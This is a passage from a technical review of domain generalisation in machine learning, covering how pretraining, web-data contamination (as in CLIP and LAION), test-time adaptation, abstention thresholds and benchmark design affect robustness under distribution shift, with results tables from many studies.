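The rule has an exception when the training data contain only a few examples that contradict a spurious correlation. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave 90% of the training images a class-specific tint and the rest a random one, pretraining provided some effective robustness, even though the shift was still in-support. They suggest that the pretrained networks generalised better from the few randomly tinted images. Tu and colleagues had earlier found that pretraining made language models more robust to spurious correlations because the models learned more from rare counterexamples.

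Pretraining can also make extrapolation worse. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Salman and colleagues with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 was highly sensitive to tennis balls in the picture, which are a class in ImageNet but not in CIFAR-10. A network trained only on CIFAR-10 largely ignored them. If tennis balls began to appear in the test photographs, the pretrained network would be less robust than the other.

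In all these experiments, an input counts as outside the support if it lies outside the support of the fine-tuning data. The two billion captioned web images used for pretraining must include many drawings and tinted photographs, and probably some upside-down ones. The experiments therefore show that pretraining helps with inputs missing from the fine-tuning data, but not that it helps with inputs missing from both datasets.

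### Information about the test domain in ImageNet weights

Even the standard ImageNet weights may contain information about supposedly unseen domains. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* points out that many of the benchmarks' hidden domains consist of photographs, as ImageNet does. To see how much these weights contribute, the study compared fine-tuning the whole network on the other domains with freezing it and training only the last layer, which relies heavily on the pretrained features.

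The table shows the results for PACS. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the features of two sets of images, and a higher value means the sets are less alike.

| Hidden domain | FID from ImageNet | Accuracy, last layer only | Accuracy, whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 104 | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| Art | 128 | 71.8% | 86.1% |
| Cartoons | 149 | 53.8% | 80.4% |
| Sketches | 210 | 45.9% | 77.1% |

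On photographs, fine-tuning the whole network did not improve accuracy, so that accuracy must come mostly from pretraining. Fine-tuning helped more on domains that looked less like ImageNet. On Office-Home, training only the last layer gave a higher average accuracy (67.9%) than fine-tuning the whole network (65.5%).

The study recommends self-supervised pretraining, which uses the images without their labels. This removes the ImageNet categories, some of which are also in the test. With one such set of weights (MoCo-v2), fine-tuning the whole network again did better on Office-Home than training a single layer, by 57.3% to 43.4%. This result does not prove that self-supervised pretraining removes the leak, because the pretraining still uses the same ImageNet photographs and its features may be harder for a single layer to use.

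The choice of weights also affected the ranking of ten algorithms. With MoCo-v2 weights, and two hidden domains at a time on the larger datasets, Fishr fell from third to eighth and RSC rose from seventh to second. SWAD, the weight-averaging method, came first every time. It beat ERM by 3.3 points with both the supervised and the MoCo-v2 weights, so its advantage doesn't seem to depend on ImageNet labels.

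### Near-duplicates of the test images

Web-scale pretraining makes the same problem worse. CLIP trains an image network and a text network together, so that an image and its caption get similar features. It can then classify a picture without further training by comparing the picture with short descriptions such as "a photo of a dog". It is far more accurate on sketches and renditions than networks trained on ImageNet. But LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images used to train open versions of CLIP, contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet Sketch.

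Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested whether training images similar to the test images explain CLIP's performance. CLIP correctly recognised about 35% of sketches with no close match in the training data and up to 69% of those with duplicates. Common objects may be both easier to recognise and more often duplicated, which could also explain this correlation, so the researchers also changed the training data.

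Researchers started with about 200 million LAION images plus the ImageNet training set. For every test sketch, they found the most similar ImageNet training image and removed all LAION images that resembled the sketch more closely than that image did. This removed 8.3 million images and left the training set no closer to any test sketch than ImageNet is. They then retrained CLIP from scratch on the remaining images.

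Removing near-duplicates of the test images from CLIP's training set lowered its accuracy on ImageNet Sketch from 50.2% to 44.8%. A network trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would be expected to reach about 14%. Near-duplicates therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage. But the training set still contained many other sketches. For example, if the test set included a sketch of a dog, the method removed similar dog sketches but left sketches of cats.

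### Training on photographs only

Domain contamination occurs when the training data contains other examples from the supposedly unseen domain, even if none of them resembles a particular test image. To measure its effect, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues tried to remove all renditions, such as paintings, drawings and clip art, from the training data (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024).

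They hand-labelled 19,000 random LAION images as natural, rendition or ambiguous, based mainly on texture. Natural images preserved fine texture, as photographs do, while renditions had flat or simplified textures. Collages, images consisting mainly of text and other mixed cases were labelled ambiguous. They trained domain classifiers on 13,000 of these images and kept the rest for choosing and testing the classifiers.

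They set the classifiers' thresholds so that 98% of the validation images classified as natural really were natural. This discarded more than half of the natural images but left 57 million images, which form the dataset LAION-Natural. A second classifier, built with Cohen-Wang and colleagues' density ratio, picked out 16 million renditions. The earlier study had removed the near-duplicates from its training set, but at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions.

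The researchers also cleaned the test sets, several of which mixed photographs and renditions. They then trained CLIP from scratch on four datasets of equal size. The table shows its accuracy, averaged over the cleaned test sets.

| 57 million training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
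| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing 13 million natural images with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than one point. The dataset size, network and training method were the same, so exposure to renditions must account for the difference. The model trained on the random LAION sample, which contained fewer renditions (an estimated 4.5 to 8 million), did almost as well.

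The network trained on natural images still did much better than guessing, which would score below 1%. Some of its accuracy may be due to renditions that the classifier missed. The classifier's precision was 95% on separate test data, so nearly three million of the 57 million images may not be purely natural, although many are probably borderline cases. In another experiment, networks trained on more natural images needed far fewer added renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Natural images therefore seem to give a network features useful for other styles.

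Scale is the main limit on this evidence. Mayilvahanan and colleagues repeated the comparison with 4 to 57 million images. At every size, the network trained on natural images was about 40% as accurate on most sets of renditions as one trained on random web images. They expect the result to hold for larger datasets, but the largest CLIP models train on billions of images, and nobody has tested a collection of that size without renditions. Additional natural images could still improve accuracy on renditions, because the ratio stays constant if both networks improve by the same proportion. The study covered only one pair of domains, and the boundary between cameras or hospitals might be harder to define.

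### Separating exposure from features that carry over

Let $a_0$ be a network's accuracy in the test domain after training on a narrow set of domains. Let $a_-$ be its accuracy after training on many domains but not the test domain, and $a_+$ its accuracy when the training data include the test domain too. The total gain from broader training then has two parts:

$$a_+-a_0=(a_--a_0)+(a_+-a_-)$$

The part in the first bracket comes from features that carry over from other domains, and the part in the second comes from exposure to the test domain. Measuring the two parts requires controlling the pretraining data.

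Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) did this with smaller training sets, of about 0.5 to 10 million images, in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* They combined collections of mostly photographs with selected styles from DomainNet, and kept training set size roughly constant. The table shows accuracy on sketches, with the same test classes each time.

| Styles in training besides photographs | Accuracy on sketches |
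|---|---|
| None | 19.5% |
| Other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of some of the wrong answers | 28.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of objects not among the possible answers | 36.9% |
| Other styles, and sketches of the test classes | 44.3% |

Of the total gain of 24.8 points, 10.6 came from other styles and 14.2 required sketches, so both explanations of CLIP's success are partly right. The proportions depend on which styles are available, since clip art and quick drawings are similar to sketches.

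The middle rows may explain why removing near-duplicates lowered accuracy so little. After training on sketches of other objects, CLIP could partly combine what it had learned about sketches with what it had learned about dogs from photographs. Kempf and colleagues suggest that this kept accuracy high in the earlier experiment, where many other sketches remained, but add that other factors could have contributed.

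Partial exposure can also reduce accuracy. When the training data included sketches of some possible answers but not of the correct ones, accuracy was two points lower than with no sketches. The network may have learned that a sketch always shows one of the objects it had seen sketched. Accuracy did not drop when the training sketches showed objects that were not among the possible answers.

Quick drawings were an exception. When the training set included quick drawings of some classes, CLIP recognised new drawings of those classes 50.7% of the time but drawings of other classes only 1.7%. Kempf and colleagues compared the network's internal features and found that it processed quick drawings more separately from the other styles. Training on a domain therefore doesn't guarantee that a network can recognise every class in it.

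In Galstyan and colleagues' experiment, frozen ImageNet features worked very well on images from a new Camelyon17 hospital. Exposure to similar images in pretraining can hardly explain this, because ImageNet consists mainly of photographs of animals and objects, not stained tissue. The features evidently carried over to a very different kind of image.

### What fine-tuning adds to CLIP

Recent domain generalisation methods often start from CLIP, so their results reflect both pretraining and fine-tuning. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) separated these effects on five DomainBed datasets. For each test image, they measured how similar its CLIP features were to those of its correct label before any fine-tuning, and called this the alignment score. They dropped images scoring below 0.15, many of which were mislabelled,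 and those above 0.4, which often contained the label as text. They classed the remaining images as "in-pretraining" if they scored at least 0.21 and "out-of-pretraining" if they scored lower.

The table gives average accuracy in the hidden domains. CLIPood, like MIRO, keeps the fine-tuned network close to the pretrained one.

| Method | High alignment | Low alignment |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% |
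| ERM | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CORAL | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| SWAD | 78.6% | 51.1% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| MIRO with weight averaging | 84.1% | 57.2% |
| Training data include the test domain | 91.0% | 75.8% |

ERM did worse than CLIP without any fine-tuning, so ordinary training on the other domains damaged more useful features than it added. The best methods avoided this and came close to a network trained on the test domain, but mainly on well-aligned images, which CLIP already matched well with their labels. CLIPood was 6.3 points behind that network on well-aligned images and 18.7 points behind on poorly aligned ones. The gap was largest on the camera-trap photographs of Terra Incognita, where the best method reached 24.9% on poorly aligned images and the network trained on the test domain reached 83.2%.

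An "out-of-pretraining" image may well resemble images in the pretraining data. The alignment score measures how well CLIP has learned to connect an image with its label, whatever the reason. Images with small objects or distracting backgrounds tended to score lower, and even the network trained on the test domain was less accurate on the low-scoring group. The score also uses the correct label, so it is bound to predict accuracy to some extent.

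Teterwak and colleagues also looked for the most similar image in LAION-400M to each test image. The similarity between the two images predicted accuracy only weakly after fine-tuning, although it had predicted CLIP's accuracy on sketches well without fine-tuning. Having similar images in the pretraining data may not be enough for high accuracy if the network hasn't learned to connect them with the right words.

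### Distortions that are rare on the web

Researchers can also create test images that are unlikely to be in the training data, instead of removing a domain from it. The older test set ImageNet-C adds blur, noise and similar defects to ImageNet photographs. These defects were new to networks trained on clean photographs, but web collections contain many blurred and noisy pictures. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore designed six stranger distortions and applied each at five strengths to photographs from 16 broad classes.

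There is no proof that LAION lacks such images, but there is some evidence that they are less familiar than those in ImageNet-C. The FID between LAION and the new images is about 70, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C. The table shows the accuracy of a large CLIP network fine-tuned on ImageNet, before and after additional fine-tuning on 336,000 images with the same distortions.

| Distortion | Before | After |
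|---|---|---|
| Mosaic of small pictures | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Bent vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Digital glitches | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Checkerboard of light and dark squares | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Overlapping geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Patches from other images | 24.6% | 67.4% |

The network's average accuracy was 57% before exposure to the distortions, whereas guessing would score about 6%, so it recognised many objects despite distortions it had probably rarely or never seen. Exposure to the distortions raised the average to 88%. As with the sketches, carried-over features gave a substantial part of the achievable accuracy, and exposure added much of the rest.

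Li and colleagues also showed the images to 19 people and compared the best person with the best of 58 vision models for each distortion. The models were about as accurate as people on the mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, and much more accurate on the other three. They made different mistakes from people and probably used cues such as the background. Some distortions leave parts of the photograph intact, so a network can succeed by finding familiar details without interpreting the new pattern around them.

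### Language models trained only on old text

Researchers can control what a language model has seen by selecting its training text by publication date. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a seven-billion-parameter model, on English text from 1700 to 1913. To check the cut-off, they measured the probability the model assigned to descriptions of historical events. For events after 1913, this probability fell as the date of the event got later, while a modern model's probabilities changed little with the date.

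A strict date cut-off is hard to achieve because libraries and websites add modern notes to scanned books. Luo and colleagues report that Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model with a cut-off of 1930, correctly named the US president of 1936. They removed library stamps, web addresses and similar traces from their own data, but acknowledge that some leakage may remain.

TypewriterLM answered 43.3% of an easy set of school science questions correctly, while Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model, answered 77.4%. This difference can't be attributed to unfamiliar subjects alone, because TypewriterLM's old corpus is also much smaller and contains scanning errors.

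A programming test gives a cleaner comparison. *Introducing talkie* compared models trained on text from before 1931 with models of the same architecture trained on the web. Each model got a few Python functions as examples and 100 attempts at every problem. Python did not exist until decades after the cut-off, so the models trained on the older text should have seen it only in those examples.

According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, the models trained on old text did far worse than their modern counterparts but improved steadily with size. All their correct programs were single lines or small changes to an example. One model received a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. The developers interpret this as a basic grasp of inverse functions, but with 100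 attempts per problem, a model could also find such a small change by luck.

The reverse test, with modern models and historical text, shows why exposure is hard to assess in the largest models. *Chronologic* (2026) measures how well models represent the past. When it scored models by the probabilities they gave to possible answers, the base version of talkie did best in every category, as its training data would suggest. But when models had to fill in missing passages themselves, Kimi K3 scored 85.7% and Gemini 3.7 Flash 85.8%, while the version of talkie trained to follow instructions scored 6.3%. The two modern models are far more capable in general, and they have very probably trained on digitised old books too. Without access to their training data, nobody can tell how much of their lead comes from training on texts of the period.

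## What follows for research and practice

### Finding out which failure is at work

Pretraining mostly helps with unfamiliar inputs and does little against spurious correlations, so a developer needs to know which problem is causing a model to fail before choosing a remedy. Both can occur at once, as on the FMoW satellite images, where pretraining worked best when combined with deep feature reweighting (retraining the last layer on balanced data).

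To find out why, Cohen-Wang and colleagues looked for test images that, over 64 training runs, networks trained from scratch usually got wrong but each remedy usually got right. The two remedies corrected mostly different images, and combining them corrected most of both sets. However, they retrained the last layer on labelled validation images from outside the training distribution, so some of the benefit of reweighting may come from the extra data rather than the balancing.

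The corrections overlapped more in an artificial test with CIFAR-10. In that test, 80% of the training photographs had a tint specific to their class, while the test photographs had random tints and a black border. Every test photograph therefore posed both problems, which probably explains the greater overlap.

For spurious correlations, a small, carefully built dataset can work better than a large biased one. In CelebA, where 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond, pretraining alone hardly helped. Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead fine-tuned a pretrained network on 64 images, made up of 32 photographs of women and an edited copy of each. They used an image-editing model to change the hair from blond to brown or black, or the reverse. The model tended to alter skin tone and eye colour too, so they kept only its changes to the hair. Within each pair, only hair colour could predict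 the label.

The network fine-tuned on these 64 images was accurate overall and more robust than the one fine-tuned on all of CelebA. Networks trained from scratch on edited images were also robust, but they needed many more images to reach similar accuracy. The 64 images included no men, so the pretrained network had to extrapolate to men, which it did better than the networks trained from scratch.

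A developer with only 64 images couldn't fully reproduce this experiment, because Cohen-Wang and colleagues chose the learning rate by averaging over 32 small datasets drawn from a pool of 16,000 images. Someone also has to know which feature should determine the label and be able to change it without changing anything else, which is much easier for hair colour than for a tumour in a tissue patch. Unedited images of equal numbers of blond and non-blond women also worked, but less well.

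The pattern of errors can help identify why a model fails. If a hair-colour classifier mostly fails on blond men, it probably relies on gender. If a tumour classifier fails on most patches with a new stain, the stain itself is more likely the cause. But seeing these patterns requires at least a few labelled examples of such cases.

### Collecting data from the new domain

Labelled examples from the new domain can also improve the model. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, using the records of 400,000 intensive care patients from nine databases in the United States, Europe and China. Their models predicted kidney and circulatory failure, and the blood levels of creatinine and lactate, which help doctors diagnose these conditions. For each database, they asked how many patients a model trained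 only on local data would need to match one trained on data from elsewhere.

For five of the six main databases, the external data were as useful as data from about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients. With very few local patients, using the external model unchanged worked best. With more, refitting that model on the local data worked best, until there were about 10,000 to 50,000 local patients and the external data added nothing. At a children's hospital in China, the external data were only as useful as data from about 100 local patients for predicting creatinine or lactate.

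For linear models, refitting means choosing the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i}(y_i-x_i^\top\beta)^2+\alpha\,\|\beta-\beta_{\text{source}}\|^2$$

where the sum is over local examples and $\beta_{\text{source}}$ are the coefficients of the external model. A large $\alpha$ keeps the model close to the external one, and a small $\alpha$ gives the local data more influence. Londschien and colleagues chose $\alpha$ by cross-validation on the local patients.

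They also improved the external model itself with anchor regression, which minimises

$$\sum_{e}\Big[\sum_{i\in e}(y_i-x_i^\top\beta)^2+(\gamma-1)\,n_e\,\bar r_e^{\,2}\Big]$$

Here $n_e$ is the number of examples from database $e$ and $\bar r_e$ is the model's average error there, counting overestimates and underestimates with opposite signs. If $\gamma$ is 1, this is ordinary least squares. A larger $\gamma$ penalises a model whose predictions are too high on average in one database and too low in another.

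With the best $\gamma$, the squared error in predicting creatinine fell by only about 1% to 3% on several databases, but on some of them a local model would have needed about twice as many patients to match the improved model. A developer wouldn't know the best $\gamma$, though. Cross-validation that held out one database at a time typically chose a value between 1 and 4, which was too low for the most unusual hospitals. Londschien and colleagues call their result a rare success for domain generalisation in intensive care, but acknowledge that the gains weren't uniform.

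In theory, a small local sample may not help. *Rural Readiness* (2026) proves that when an adversary chooses the domains, a few labelled examples from the new domain do not, in general, reduce the amount of data a learner needs from the other domains. In this worst case, they help only when there are enough of them to learn the task without the other domains. Real hospitals aren't chosen by an adversary, and refitting did help in intensive care, but the theorem means nobody can guarantee a benefit from the first few dozen labels.

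A sample too small for training is still useful for testing. If a model is right on 70% of 100 independently chosen patches, the standard error of that accuracy estimate is about 4.6 percentage points, small enough to reveal a fall like the one from 93% to 70% at the fifth hospital in Camelyon17.

### Adapting at test time

Test-time adaptation updates a model using the unlabelled inputs it receives after deployment. A well-known method, TENT, adjusts the scale and shift of the network's normalisation layers to make its predictions more confident. This can also make the model more confident in wrong predictions.

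Turnbull, Grover and colleagues (2026) compared eight methods in *Evaluating Test-Time Adaptation For Facial Expression Recognition Under Natural Cross-Dataset Distribution Shifts*. They trained networks on one or two of three face datasets and tested them on another. They also tested some networks on their training dataset. The table shows accuracy for three of the methods. SHOT changes the network's features, using the network's own predictions as provisional labels. T3A replaces the final classifier with an average feature vector for each class, which it updates using confident predictions.

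| Training data | Test data | No adaptation | TENT | SHOT | T3A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AffectNet | FERPlus | 58.8% | 60.1% | 58.5% | 66.3% |
| FERPlus | AffectNet | 41.8% | 39.7% | 53.2% | 43.2% |
| FERPlus | RAF-DB | 81.0% | 80.4% | 67.1% | 79.8% |
| RAF-DB | RAF-DB | 92.9% | 92.7% | 69.7% | 91.9% |

SHOT gained 11.3 points on one new dataset, lost 13.9 on another, and lost 23.2 when there was no new domain. Turnbull and colleagues suggest that SHOT works best when the new data are noisy and difficult, as in AffectNet. The results may also vary because SHOT encourages the network to use all the classes about equally often, which could do harm if some expressions are rare in the test data. Without labels, a developer would struggle to tell whether SHOT will help or do harm.

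Adaptation can also go wrong over time. *Effortless Active Labeling for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) reports results for a network tested on fifteen kinds of image corruption, one after another. The network's average error was 60.2% without adaptation and 87.1% with TENT, because with TENT it misclassified almost every image from the sixth corruption onwards. SAR and ETA, which adapt more selectively, reduced the error to about 49%.

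The best method also depends on the type of shift. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) finds that updating the normalisation layers works well on corrupted images but is less competitive on natural shifts. According to *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (2025), results on medical images also depend heavily on the learning rate, the number of updates and how many layers change, and without labels there is no validation set for choosing these settings.

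*When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* (Jhawar and Wang, 2026) shows that unlabelled inputs may not contain enough information to predict whether adaptation will help. In the paper's simplest model, a single measurement follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 2 in one class and −2 in the other. The two classes are equally common, so the best threshold is zero. The adaptation method moves the threshold to the average of the new measurements.

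Suppose this average is 1. Every measurement may have risen by 1, perhaps because of a new scanner, or the first class may have become more common. With many new measurements, the error rates are as follows.

| Reason for the new average | Error with the old threshold | Error with the new threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Every measurement rose by 1 | 8.0% | 2.3% |
| The first class rose from 50% to 75% of cases | 2.3% | 11.9% |

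No method that uses only the average can choose correctly in both cases. The full distribution would distinguish the two cases, so the choice of what to measure matters. Even if the scanner caused the change, adaptation can do harm when there are few measurements, because the estimated average is noisy. Adaptation then helps only if the true change exceeds roughly $\sqrt{5/n}$, or about 0.22 for $n=100$ measurements.

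Jhawar and Wang found a similar problem with real networks on a version of DomainNet. They compared four adaptation methods with leaving the network unchanged. They presented the same images either in random order or with similar images close together, and the best of the five options changed with the order in 33 of 36 comparisons. A selector that ignored order picked the best option in 46% of test cases, no better than never adapting. A selector that used eleven numbers describing how the network's outputs changed over time picked it in 93%. But on another dataset, when the researchers varied the order and class frequencies at random, information about order gave no advantage.

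Given these results, it makes sense to keep the original model available and compare it with the adapted one on a small labelled sample.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs and abstaining

A model can also abstain when it is uncertain, so that a pathologist checks the difficult patches, for example. Let $s(x)$ be the model's confidence in its prediction for input $x$, and suppose it answers only if $s(x)$ is at least $\tau$. Two quantities then matter:

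$$\text{coverage}=P(s(x)\ge\tau),\qquad \text{risk}=P(f(x)\ne y\mid s(x)\ge\tau)$$

Raising $\tau$ lowers coverage, but it lowers risk only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong, and this tendency can weaken in a new domain. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) tested abstention under several artificial shifts and at a new Camelyon17 hospital. As the shifts grew stronger, the models fell further behind an ideal selector, because their confidence no longer separated easy inputs from hard ones.

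Better confidence scores can help a model decide when to abstain. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) uses likelihood ratios, which compare how typical an input is of the inputs the model gets right with how typical it is of those the model gets wrong. These scores gave the best trade-off between risk and coverage among the methods it tested. They also helped on shifted versions of ImageNet with a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, so the gain doesn't depend on large-scale pretraining.

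Setting the threshold is still a problem even when the score is good. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tested several rules for setting it on decision models built from two language models, in nine shifted environments. One rule was meant to keep the risk at or below 10%, with at most a 10% chance of failing to do so. The table compares this rule with a conformal method, which returns a set of possible answers and controls how often the set contains the right one, but does not control the error among the inputs it answers.

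| Rule | Language model | Inputs answered | Error on those inputs | Tests above the 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-limiting threshold | First | 37.9% | 6.4% | 5 of 27 |
| Risk-limiting threshold | Second | 55.8% | 4.8% | 3 of 27 |
| Conformal sets | First | 53.6% | 24.5% | 14 of 27 |
| Conformal sets | Second | 73.8% | 12.1% | 9 of 27 |

The risk-limiting rule kept the average error low but left 44% to 62% of the inputs unanswered. It exceeded the limit somewhat more often than intended, though 27 tests are too few to measure a 10% failure rate precisely.

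Some systems reject inputs that are unfamiliar, rather than inputs whose predictions are uncertain. This can work against generalisation, because a patch with a new stain may be unfamiliar but easy to classify. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) finds that training a model to be uncertain about unusual examples often makes it less accurate under mild shifts. But *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that a model shouldn't try to handle every shifted input, because some contain artefacts that make a reliable prediction impossible. There is no general boundary between shifts a model should handle and those it should reject, so developers have to decide which changes their model should tolerate and test those separately.

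### Predicting the right algorithm from the dataset

If each algorithm suits only some shifts, a developer would benefit from knowing which to use before training. In *OOD-Chameleon*, Jiang and Teney (2024) tried to learn this choice from past results. They created 720 small tasks from CelebA by varying the number of images and how common each combination of label and attribute was. On each task they trained models with five algorithms: ERM, GroupDRO, repeating examples from rare groups, removing examples from common groups, and logit adjustment, which changes the loss to favour rare groups.

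They then trained a small network, the selector, to predict which algorithms would do well. Its inputs included the size of the training set, the strength of the spurious correlation and the imbalance of the labels and attributes. They trained it on 80% of the CelebA tasks and tested it on the rest and on tasks from other datasets, including MetaShift, where the task is to tell cats from dogs and the attribute is whether the animal is indoors or outdoors. The table shows the average error in the worst group.

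| Choice of algorithm | CelebA, ResNet-18 | CelebA, CLIP | MetaShift, ResNet-18 | MetaShift, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always ERM | 57.8% | 49.1% | 47.1% | 35.6% |
| Always the best single algorithm | 49.8% | 41.4% | 40.1% | 28.0% |
| The selector's choice | 47.7% | 39.1% | 39.0% | 27.2% |
| The best algorithm for each task | 44.9% | 36.3% | 36.4% | 24.5% |

The selector beat every fixed choice of algorithm, even on a dataset it hadn't trained on. But a single algorithm that handles imbalance could provide most of the gain over ERM, and the selector added only 0.8 to 2.3 points. A simple decision tree did almost as well as the network, and its rules were readable. It selected removing common examples when the shift was severe and data were fairly plentiful, logit adjustment when the shift was large and data were scarce, and ERM or repeating rare examples when the shift was mild.

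These results concern changes in the proportions of known groups. Jiang and Teney used only two classes and two attribute values per task, and left WILDS for future work. They also assume that the selector will work only for shifts within the range it was trained on. Choosing an algorithm for a new kind of shift is therefore also an extrapolation problem.

### Designing more informative benchmarks

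A paper that proposes an algorithm should state which invariance it assumes and how a developer would choose its settings without labels from the test domain. In DomainBed, how settings were chosen affected accuracy more than the algorithm did. The training data can't confirm the assumed invariance, but experts can judge whether it is plausible if it is specific. For example, a pathologist can assess the claim that stain colour doesn't affect the diagnosis, but not the claim that a network's features are invariant.

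Researchers should also test on both new kinds of input and changed correlations, and report the results separately, because one unusual dataset such as Colored MNIST can distort an average. Most datasets with reversed correlations are artificial, however, and success on them may not carry over to real data. The natural interventions that Salaudeen and colleagues recommend, such as a change in hospital policy that alters who receives a drug, would be more convincing. If a method uses information about the new domain, such as an annotator's age, the baseline should have it too.

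The pretraining data need checking too. Even in ImageNet, Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimate that at least 0.4% of the training images, or about 5,000, are renditions rather than photographs. They also found that at least 5% of the images in several test sets, including ImageNet-R, belonged to the opposite domain. Many companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't check it. Researchers can instead use models trained on public data, or create test images that are unlikely to exist on the web.

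Researchers who propose a new method should rerun the main baselines with the same network, augmentation and tuning budget, instead of copying scores from earlier papers. Repeating all of DomainBed would take a lot of compute, but a smaller comparison with plain ERM, well-tuned ERM with weight averaging, and the closest competing method would largely show whether the new method is better, if it used several random seeds.

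### Whether broader data make the problem less pressing

Mayilvahanan and colleagues want domain generalisation to become a central test of large models again. CLIP did much worse on renditions when trained only on natural images, so they argue that the problems of the ImageNet era remain and that training on web data creates only an illusion of generalisation. They also argue that researchers can't measure whether robustness is improving without strictly separated domains.

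The opposing view is that users care whether a model recognises sketches, not whether it has seen them before. If a developer can add sketches to the training data, that may be cheaper and more reliable than inventing an algorithm that works without them. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a survey of methods for labelling every pixel of an image, accepts this as a practical strategy. Many of the methods it covers are supposed to learn from computer-generated scenes alone but also use real photographs from ImageNet or the web. The survey objects that this makes scientific comparisons unfair and avoids the problem the methods were meant to solve.

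Both positions are reasonable, because a test with strictly separated domains measures how well a model extrapolates and a test of the finished product measures how useful it is. The first test matters most for domains that developers can't cover in advance, such as images from a scanner that doesn't exist yet.

Broader data also help less as they accumulate. Londschien and colleagues describe an earlier finding for intensive care models that quadrupling the external data helped about as much as doubling the local data. At that rate, if data from 400,000 external patients helped as much as data from 4,000 local ones, matching 8,000 local patients would take about 1.6 million external ones. The benefit may be smaller still for an unusual hospital, since more records from adult wards may do little to improve a model used for children.
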